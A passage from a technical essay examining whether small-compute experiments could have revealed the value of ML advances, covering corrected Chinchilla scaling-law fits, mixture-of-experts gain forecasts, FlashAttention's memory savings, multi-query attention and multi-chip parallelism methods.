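| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer converts the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. Ignoring it understates the compute of the larger models by roughly 10% and that of the smallest by roughly 90%.

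Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Many of the smallest models would ideally have finished training before the warmup ended. These models needed extra text to get past it, which made it look as if small models need a lot of text and larger ones need little more.

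The third correction was to tune the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for every model size. With Kaplan's batch of about half a million tokens, a small model trained for the best length gets only a few hundred updates, probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch problem and adjusted for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.72 when they tuned the settings without correcting the other two mistakes.

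Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed Kaplan's learning rate, which declined on the same long schedule for every run, so runs that ended early looked worse than they should have. This does raise the loss, but it barely affects the exponent. When Porian and colleagues corrected it, their estimate of the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they eventually matched the Chinchilla rule without lowering the learning rate during training. Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion with small experiments. The much larger 2022 study found the right rule but did not establish why the old one was wrong.

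### Recovering the right rule with small runs

The largest runs in Porian and colleagues' fit used 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about 1/23,000 of what DeepMind spent on training Chinchilla, the model it built to test the rule. Extrapolating to Chinchilla's compute, they predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The runs for the final fit took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, and the search for good settings took another 2.04 × 10²⁰. Together, these 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would cost about $900 at the rental prices used earlier, although small models use chips less efficiently than this estimate assumes. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single run at the top budget of Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP experiment used about eight times as much compute as Porian and colleagues' fit and search combined.

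Pearce and Song trained five even smaller models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, using about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the largest. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. I would not put much weight on the second decimal, since the models span only a factor of six in size and have a context length of only 16 tokens. The exponent was 0.58 when they used one learning rate for all five models instead of the best rate for each.

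Both groups knew the answer before they started. Each of Porian and colleagues' corrections moved the exponent towards 0.5, and a researcher in 2020 without that target might have stopped at 0.6. Even so, stopping there would have captured most of the benefit. If a rule with an exponent of 0.6 agrees with Chinchilla's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, it gives a model about three times too large at Gopher's budget. By the refitted formula, that wastes about a third of the compute, whereas following Kaplan's rule wastes 85%. The IsoFLOP curves are shallow around their minimum, so a moderate error in model size raises the loss only slightly. Finding a useful scaling rule therefore requires much less precision than choosing between two methods whose losses are nearly equal.

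There were also warning signs in the small runs. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other when extrapolated. Their rule increases training text so slowly as compute grows that, at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the predicted loss falls below the minimum their data formula allows for that much text. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, which they could locate only to within a factor of ten, and speculated that it might mark the best performance Transformers can reach. Megatron-Turing NLG later used almost exactly that much compute. The other possible explanation was that the rule recommended too little text, which would have been worth testing with a few more small experiments.

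Porian and colleagues found another sign of a faulty set-up, one that can be spotted without knowing the right answer. A simple scaling law fitted to their small runs extrapolated well to larger ones when the settings were tuned, but poorly with the faulty set-ups. To check the tuned version, they trained a model of 901 million parameters with 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss matched the predicted trend. A careful team in 2020 could have used this test to discover that something was wrong with its small models, though not necessarily what.

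The small runs were large enough to yield the right rule, but their size contributed to the error. All three mistakes matter less as models grow, so the same careless set-up would have given a better rule at larger scale.

### What the large runs added

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, training a model of 2.80 billion parameters and one of 4.74 billion. The smaller model, close to the size their own rule recommended, ended with the lower loss. That compute budget was about 1/600 of Gopher's, slightly too much to count as a small experiment but far less than a frontier run used.

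They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and had lower loss on every part of a large public collection of text. It also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. Small experiments could not have shown the improvement on exam questions, because models as small as those Porian and colleagues trained can do few such tasks.

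The comparison is a weaker test of the exact rule. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare. Their methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained only one model, at the top of that range. The result confirmed that Gopher was much too large for its training text, but not whether 70 billion parameters was better than 50 billion. They also found that the best size grew more slowly at high compute than a straight line predicts, so the best models may be somewhat smaller than their rule predicts.

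More compute did not prevent mistakes in fitting either. Besiroglu and colleagues found these mistakes without any new training runs. They reconstructed the data for the third method from the published graphs and found that the fitted formula did not match them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the team had rounded the published constants enough to bias predictions. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

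### How researchers fit scaling rules now

Later work has mostly upheld the rule, but it has also found more ways that such fits can go wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its recommendations still held. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that changes in the training set-up or the fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases even in the parabolas used by the IsoFLOP method.

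Much of the recent work concerns which small runs to do. Training every model at 20 tokens per parameter saves compute, but model size and the amount of training text then always grow together, so the fit can't easily separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio and tested them at others. In those tests, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

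*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the other two and usually extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. On one collection of runs, the choice between this formula and Chinchilla's mattered much more when the small runs used for the fit were poorly spread. When the fit used a full grid of model sizes and text lengths, the error on the most distant predictions was 2.3 for *Skaling*'s formula and 2.5 for Chinchilla's. When it used only a sparse, L-shaped selection from the grid, the errors were 1.6 and 9.8.

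## Do mixture-of-experts models show their value at small scale?

A mixture-of-experts model reaches a given loss with several times less compute than an ordinary one, and researchers could see this in models that cost little to train. Forecasting how the gain would change with size was much harder. A 2022 study of 168 models predicted that the gain would shrink as models grew, while a 2024 study with smaller runs predicted the opposite.

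### How a router picks experts

A Transformer layer contains self-attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this one network with many, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small extra component, the router, chooses which experts process each token:

1. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert.
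2. It turns the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1.
3. It selects the k experts with the highest probabilities, where k is often 1 or 2.
4. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by those probabilities: y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x).

The weights in the last step make the router trainable. Choosing an expert is all or nothing, but the probabilities change smoothly, so training can adjust them.

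Suppose a Transformer has 16 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. An ordinary, or *dense*, layer has 12 × 1,024² parameters by the counts in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). Two thirds of them are in the feed-forward network. The second column below describes a model that replaces that network with 64 experts, each the same size as the original, and uses one per token.

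| | Dense | 64 experts, one used |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (used for each token) | 201 million | 201 million |
| Total parameters | 201 million | 8.7 billion |
| Training compute per token (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Memory for parameters, at 2 bytes each | 0.4 GB | 17 GB |

The router adds only about 0.5% to the active parameters. The main overhead is in memory and communication. Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, so each token's vector has to travel to the chip that holds its expert and back. If too many tokens choose the same expert, its chip becomes a bottleneck while others sit idle.

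Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, dealt with this in two ways. They capped the number of tokens per expert at slightly more than an equal share. With a million tokens in a batch, 64 experts and a 25% margin, each expert takes about 20,000 tokens, and any surplus tokens skip the layer. They also added a penalty for uneven routing to the training loss,

0.01 × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With perfectly even routing the penalty is 0.01. If the router confidently sent every token to one of 64 experts, it would be 0.64.

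Even with balanced routing, a mixture-of-experts model can run slower than a dense model that uses the same FLOP. On 32 of Google's TPU cores, a dense model processed 1,600 examples per second, while versions with 128 experts and the same feed-forward compute per token processed 860 to 1,000.

### Large gains in small models

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, put mixture-of-experts layers between the LSTM layers of language models in 2017, the same year the Transformer was introduced. These layers had up to thousands of experts but used only a few for each example.

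Fedus and colleagues simplified the design by sending each token to only one expert, and compared it with T5-Base, a dense Transformer with 223 million parameters. Their 64-expert version had 3.8 billion parameters. It reached in 60,000 training steps the loss that T5-Base reached in 450,000, and took one-seventh of the time on the same chips. It also reached the same quality as T5-Large 2.5 times as fast, although T5-Large uses 3.5 times as much compute per token.

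These experiments used little compute, even for 2021. If each step used about a million tokens, as in the main training runs, the 60,000 steps took roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The advantage also appeared well before step 450,000. After 100,000 steps, a version with 128 experts had a loss of 1.56, compared with 1.73 for T5-Base. Versions with only 2, 4 or 8 experts also beat T5-Base.

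Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts as a compute-dependent method whose largest benefits come above 10²³ FLOP. But their estimate of a sevenfold gain comes from this comparison with a 223-million-parameter model, so it is better evidence that the method works at small scale.

A small experiment could still have failed for other reasons. With the usual starting values for the parameters, three short runs of a 32-expert model had an average loss of 3.60, and their losses varied widely. Making the starting values ten times smaller lowered the average to 2.72 and made their losses nearly equal. Another 32-expert model failed to train in 16-bit arithmetic until Fedus and colleagues did the router's calculations in 32 bits. Someone who tried the method once with standard settings might reasonably have given up on it.

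### The forecast that the gain would shrink

At DeepMind, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) carried out the first large study of how the gain changes with size, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts, using three routing methods. Routing lowered the loss at every size. The basic form of their law is

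log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E here is the number of experts, not the irreducible loss. The full version also limits the effect of very small and very large numbers of experts. The important term is the one with c. If c is positive, adding experts helps a large model less than a small one, and c was positive for all three methods.

With the best method, loss scaled with the number of experts, E, as E^(−0.035) for the smallest models and E^(−0.019) for the largest. For 64 experts, that implies a loss about 14% below the dense model's at 15 million parameters but only 8% below it at 1.3 billion. In the same study, dense models' loss fell with the number of parameters, N, as N^(−0.078), so a dense model would need about 6.5 times as many parameters to match the small mixture-of-experts model and 2.8 times as many to match the large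 one. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so these ratios are also compute-equivalent gains. If the law held at larger sizes, the gain would disappear at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

Clark and colleagues warned that the forecast cut-off depended heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with more of them. They also calculated that changing b by only 0.01 would move one of the lower cut-offs from 85 billion to 9 billion parameters. A single 7-billion-parameter model they trained with that routing method still clearly beat its dense counterpart. They concluded that routing would remain useful up to more than 900 billion parameters, which is more favourable than the paper's later reputation suggests.

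The weakness in the runs was that every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. That is about 8,700 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 100 for the largest, and 0.14 for the hypothetical model at the cut-off. The Chinchilla rule, which many of the same researchers published later that year, recommends about 20. The forecast was for a model trained on less than a hundredth of the recommended amount of text. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six scaling laws for these models, and Clark and colleagues' is the only one without a term for the amount of training text.

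### The opposite trend

Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text. They trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts. Splitting each expert into G smaller ones, and sending each token to G times as many, leaves the expert compute per token unchanged but gives the router more combinations to choose from. Their law for mixture-of-experts models is

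L = 0.47 + (2.1/G^0.58 + 18.1)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

where N now counts all parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For dense models they found

L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

They then worked out the best model size, training length and expert size for each compute budget. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP should match a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the ratio should exceed 40. Both figures are extrapolations, because their largest mixture-of-experts run used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual approximation.

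Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier forecast to its fixed training length and fixed expert size. They argue that mixture-of-experts models need longer training, so dense models eventually overtake them if models grow but the amount of text does not. This is plausible, but their published constants do not imply it. The terms for training text in their two scaling laws cross at only about 1,300 tokens. At 130 billion tokens, this term adds 0.72 to the predicted loss for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense models, a difference too large for the other terms to reverse at any model size.

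Two other experiments support the explanation better. Clark and colleagues trained a few of their 15-million-parameter models on four times as much text, which helped the model with 512 experts more than the dense one, lowering their losses by 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) measured the best training length for both kinds of model. According to their formulas, a mixture-of-experts model should train on about 1.5 times as much text as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 10²² FLOP. A study that fixes the amount of text will therefore disadvantage mixture-of-experts models more as they get larger.

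Small runs had established that the method worked, but the trend forecast in 2022 depended on what the researchers held constant as the models grew. More compute would not have corrected the forecast. The largest runs in the 2022 study used about 10²¹ FLOP, over ten times as much as any in the 2024 study. Training every model on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken less compute, since all of them received at least 100.

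### A forecast tested at larger scale

Tian and colleagues also provide the best check on which trend is right. They trained over 300 models, mostly to compare designs at budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, choosing model sizes and training lengths from scaling laws they had fitted first. The gain increased with compute for every mixture-of-experts design they tested. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token, their fitted formula gives these gains:

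| Compute (FLOP) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9 |
| 10²⁰ | 4.5 |
| 10²² | 7.2 |

The gain grows roughly as C^0.1, much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP costs a few dollars, so almost any researcher who can get the routing to work could obtain a nearly threefold gain.

To test the forecast for 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventh of the dense model's compute. This supports the trend's direction and approximate size, but it is only one pair of models, trained with far less compute than a frontier run. The formula predicts a gain of about 20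 times at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute of the largest known run, but this extrapolates over five more factors of ten.

### Why the estimates range from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models in their estimate of total progress. They did not measure this gain, because they considered the models hard to build and test at small scale. They judged from earlier papers that it was at most about 2, but acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might produce a gain that grows.

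Of the papers Gundlach and colleagues cite, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strictest comparison. It gave both kinds of model the same total number of parameters, so the mixture-of-experts model had no extra memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token, so it can process more tokens with the same total compute. To keep the amount of distinct text equal, Li and colleagues trained it on the same text more than once. With about 20% of its parameters active, it beat the dense model at both 2 billion and 7 billion total parameters. Gundlach and colleagues describe this paper as showing that mixture-of-experts models approach dense performance with roughly twice the compute, but its main finding is that they can outperform dense models with the same compute.

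| Study | Gain in compute | Budget (FLOP) | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | 7 to 7.5 | about 10²⁰ | Compute per token |
| Clark and colleagues | 6.5, falling to 2.8 | 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | Active parameters and training text |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20, rising above 40 | 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ | Loss, with the best design at each budget |
| Tian and colleagues | 2.9, rising to 7.2 | 10¹⁸ to 10²² | Loss, with a fixed share of active experts |
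| Gundlach and colleagues | at most 2 | any | Varies between the papers they cite |
| Li and colleagues | above 1, size not given | 9 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²¹ | Total parameters, compute and distinct text |

The figures for Clark and colleagues come from the calculation above, which uses their exponents for 64 experts. The first four studies let the mixture-of-experts model have many more total parameters, so the gains they measure come partly from using extra memory. A developer with plenty of memory gets these larger gains, but Li and colleagues' result is more relevant when the chips' memory is already full.

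This does not explain why Krajewski and colleagues report 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP when Tian and colleagues' formula gives 4.5. The two teams used different designs, and Tian and colleagues trained their models on more than three times the optimal amount of text. Krajewski and colleagues' estimate also relies on a dense model at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, far above the budgets of their mixture-of-experts runs. Their irreducible loss of 0.47 is also suspiciously low. Studies discussed earlier found 1.7 to 1.9, and different text and tokenisers probably explain only part of the gap. The lower estimate seems more trustworthy because Tian and colleagues checked their formula with a larger pair of models.

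The gain also depends on the task. Clark and colleagues calculated that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model with 370 million parameters on their own validation text, 535 million on The Pile, a public text collection, and only 284 million on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. Fedus and colleagues found that their largest models did better on trivia questions than dense models with the same loss, but often did worse on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that they treated as a measure of reasoning. A single multiplier based on loss doesn't capture these differences, and a small model may not be able to do the tasks well enough for them to show up.

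Recent work has not settled how long the gain keeps growing. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the benefit of adding experts drops sharply beyond 256, although Tian and colleagues still saw the loss falling at 256, the largest number they tried. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents. If only the constants change, the gain would stay about the same at every scale.

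## Why could FlashAttention be proved useful without a large training run?

FlashAttention only changes the order in which a chip computes self-attention. Its inventors could prove that the result stayed the same, so they only had to measure its speed, which they could do on a single chip. Mixture-of-experts models, like the other methods discussed so far, do not compute the same thing as the models they replace, so researchers have to train them to find out how good they are.

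### How FlashAttention avoids slow memory

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) traced the slowness of attention to data traffic inside the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most developers use to train models. Nvidia's A100 GPU has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, which it reads at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast.

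For a text of N tokens, standard attention computes an N × N matrix of scores and writes it to main memory. It then reads the scores back, applies the softmax, writes the weights, and reads the weights back to average the values. The queries, keys and values have only N × d numbers each, where d is the length of a key, so for long texts most of the memory traffic comes from the N × N matrices.

FlashAttention never writes that matrix to main memory. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into on-chip memory, computes the scores for one block, uses them and discards them. The difficulty is the softmax, because each weight depends on the sum over all the scores in its row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. FlashAttention handles both with running totals. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the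 sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a weighted sum of values (o). When a block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ arrives, it updates them:

m′ = max(m, max sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, o/ℓ is the output. (Later versions use this form, while the 2022 version divides by ℓ at every step.) Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2, and the second has 4 and 3. After the first block, m is 2 and ℓ is e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.368. The second block raises m to 4, so the algorithm multiplies the old sum by e⁻² to get 0.185, then adds 1.368 for the new scores. The total, 1.553, is exactly the denominator that a softmax over all four scores would use.

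Training uses the attention weights a second time to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention recomputes them using the saved m and ℓ, which takes extra operations but less time than reading them from main memory.

For a text of N tokens and attention heads of dimension d, standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from main memory. FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers the on-chip memory holds. For long texts, the ratio is about M/d², or about 12 when d = 64 and M = 50,000. This ratio doesn't depend on N, so FlashAttention should reduce traffic by about the same factor for any long text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention's operations and traffic still grow with the square of the length.

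Dao and colleagues checked this on an A100 with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium: 1,024 tokens, d = 64, 16 attention heads and 64 texts at once. Each score matrix has about a million entries, 16 times as many as the query matrix. Together the score matrices take 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and standard attention moves that much data many times.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
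| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Operations, relative to standard | 1 | 1.13 |
| Time, including the backward pass | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Standard attention moves 40.3 gigabytes of data, which takes 27 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, or about two thirds of its running time. FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic but finishes 5.7 times as fast.

### What a single GPU could settle

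The measurement in the table takes at most about 10¹² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the smallest budget in the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs. It is enough because FlashAttention computes exact attention, so there is no need to test whether it makes the model worse. Approximate attention methods, which skip or compress some of the scores, do need that test, and it requires training a model. On Long-Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, an approximate method called Linformer made training 2.5 times as fast but lowered average accuracy from 59.3% to 54.9%. FlashAttention made training 2.4 times as fast and scored 59.8%.

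Dao and colleagues also confirmed the result by training whole models. On eight A100s, GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's. All three reached a perplexity of 18.2. In smaller tests, Sanderson and colleagues cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes (a 1.27-times speed-up) for a model of about 50 million parameters and from 484 to 320 minutes (1.51 times) for one of about 110 million. These speed-ups are smaller than the gain in attention alone because the rest of the network takes as long as before. A developer can therefore forecast the speed-up for a much larger model better by timing a layer with that model's dimensions than by extrapolating from a small model.

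FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to text length, so models can learn from longer passages. Timing attention could show that this was practical, but measuring how much it improved a model did require training. GPT-2 small's perplexity improved from 18.2 with passages of 1,024 tokens to 17.5 with passages of 4,096, and the model still trained faster on the longer passages than it did with Megatron-LM on the shorter ones.

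The guarantee of identical results also holds only up to rounding. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) found about ten times as much numerical deviation in FlashAttention as in standard attention when both used a common 16-bit format, although the estimated effect on a model's parameters was smaller than that of low-precision training in general. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) studied a small GPT-2 model that trained normally for thousands of steps with 16-bit FlashAttention before its loss suddenly exploded. Turning off the division into blocks did not help. The cause was rounding errors in the attention output, which FlashAttention reuses in a shortcut during the backward pass. The errors accumulated because they tended to be in the same direction, and a small change to the rounding fixed the problem.

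A timing test would not have found this failure. It appeared after roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training on four A100s, so finding it did not require a frontier run.

### Why the gain in FLOP is about 1

The compute-equivalent gain counts operations. FlashAttention trains the same model for the same number of steps, so Sanderson and colleagues put its formal gain at 1, and counting the recomputation would make it slightly lower. In practice, FlashAttention is valuable because it lets a chip complete more operations per second, which the measure doesn't count. An estimate of algorithmic progress based only on FLOP will therefore leave out this benefit, which will look like better use of hardware.

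Sanderson and colleagues also used their training curves to measure the gain, and got 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so the 6% gain for the smaller model is probably noise. The size of that noise shows roughly how precisely such an experiment can measure any method's gain.

### Later versions and their limits

Each later version adapted the method to newer chips. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a GPU's processors but used only 35% of the arithmetic capacity of Nvidia's H100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75% by overlapping the softmax with the matrix multiplications.

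Nvidia's next-generation chip, the B200, multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster, so the exponentials became a bottleneck. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated that for a typical block the exponentials would take as long as the multiplications, 1,024 clock cycles each. They moved 10 to 25% of the exponentials to other circuits, which approximate them with a polynomial, and skipped the rescaling by e^(m − m′) when the largest score had barely changed. Their version reached 71% of the chip's capacity and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library at the time. They tested the polynomial on 4 million random numbers and found that its error was negligible compared with the 16-bit rounding error.

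The remaining gains on this chip are small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average. In one profile of the program, the multiplication circuits were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the idle time would make it only 3.7% faster. *AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to look for further gains. *FLAMIA* (2026) uses less precise numbers, offering 4-bit and 8-bit attention for training. Rounding is much coarser at that precision, so researchers again have to train models to check that quality doesn't drop.

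This work takes very little compute, but it has to be done on the chip the algorithm is designed for. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, and FlashAttention-4's main workaround for slow exponentials is less valuable on the newer B300, which computes them twice as fast as the B200.

### The dispute over multi-query attention

Multi-query attention also reduces memory traffic, but it changes the model. A Transformer normally has many attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. When a trained model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reloads them for every new token. Shazeer (2019) proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding* that all heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads.

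Shazeer first worked out why this should help. With n tokens of text, vectors of width w, h heads and b texts at once, the amount of memory access per arithmetic operation while writing is on the order of

n/w + 1/b for ordinary attention

1/w + n/(wh) + 1/b for multi-query attention

A larger batch reduces the 1/b term, but only a smaller cache or a shorter text reduces n/w.

Shazeer then tested the idea on translation models with 211 million parameters. Each trained for about two hours on a 32-core TPU cluster, using roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train the original base Transformer. The time to write one token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training speed barely changed. Quality fell slightly, with the loss rising from 1.424 to 1.439. Models that instead used fewer or smaller ordinary heads had a loss of at least 1.480.

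Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query attention as compute-dependent because its savings matter more as models grow and texts get longer. When they trained models with it, they measured compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.93 for the larger, a pattern they consider typical of methods that work better at scale. Critics of this classification reply that the experiment measured training loss, whereas multi-query attention is meant to speed up text generation, and that its benefit in large models follows from first principles.

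The critics are right about speed, because a twelvefold speed-up in a 211-million-parameter model is hard to overlook, and researchers can calculate the benefit for a large model without training it. The size of the key-value cache in bytes is 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) applies this formula to Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 64 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number. With separate keys and values for each head, a text of 128,000 tokens would need 336 gigabytes, over four times the memory of an H100. Sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in a layer would reduce that to about 5 gigabytes.

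Even measuring speed at scale did not require a new training run. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) compared the two kinds of attention in a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM cut from 118 layers to 8. This works because speed depends on the size of the matrices, not on what the model has learned.

Shazeer's formula also suggests that compute is the wrong variable, because the term n/w grows with text length but falls as the model gets wider. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that loading the cache slows larger models relatively less. In its tests on T5-XXL, Google's largest T5 model, multi-query attention cut the time per example from 1.51 to 0.24 seconds. This sixfold speed-up is smaller than the twelvefold one Shazeer found in a much smaller model. The two tests used different chips and text lengths, so they don't establish a trend,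 but they give no support to the idea that the speed-up needs a large model.

The training results are weak evidence for compute-dependence as well. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 vs. 3.542). Under Sanderson and colleagues' definition, a model that reaches the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps cannot have a gain below 1, so the reported gain of 0.93 looks like an error. The difference in loss is also no bigger than the difference between the baseline and FlashAttention, which should have the same loss.

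First principles are much less useful for predicting quality. Ainslie and colleagues trained several T5-Large models with multi-query attention from scratch. The loss spiked often during pretraining, and the models diverged immediately when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Nothing in the formula or Shazeer's short runs had indicated this instability. Their remedy, grouped-query attention, gives each group of heads its own keys and values. With eight groups, T5-XXL took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1 on average, compared with 47.2 for ordinary attention and 46.6 for multi-query. Small experiments and arithmetic could therefore have predicted the saving, but larger models were needed to find the version that preserved quality.

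### Few operations, many chips

Some methods need hardly any operations to test but cannot run on one machine. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes the total operations used to develop an innovation from its *hardware capacity*, the operations per second of all the chips its developers used. Nine of the paper's 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, but several of those nine used large clusters. The last column of the table below converts hardware capacity into A100s at the paper's rate of 16 A100s for 5,000 trillion operations per second.

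| Method | Total operations (FLOP) | Capacity (trillion FLOP per second) | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 8 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 | 160 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | Negligible | 79,872 | 256 |
| PTD-P | Negligible | 479,232 | 1,536 |

Barnett counts the operations researchers used, which can be more than they needed. FlashAttention has the highest total of the four, but most of it presumably came from full training runs that only confirmed the result.

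The other three methods spread the training of one model over many chips. ZeRO and fully sharded data parallelism divide the model's parameters and related data among the chips, so no chip needs a full copy. PTD-P combines three ways of splitting the work. All three leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so, as with FlashAttention, the main question is speed. A few training steps are enough to measure it. But the speed depends on how long the chips wait for data from one another, which changes with the number of chips. A researcher can shorten the test or remove layers from the model, but still needs many chips. The PaLM test described above used less than a tenth of the model's layers and still ran on 64 chips.

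The obstacle is access to 1,500 linked GPUs, which few researchers have. Almost any researcher could afford the operations they do in a minute. At half its capacity, PTD-P's cluster would do about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, worth around $35 at the prices used earlier.

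## Did learning from human feedback and reasoning training work on small models?

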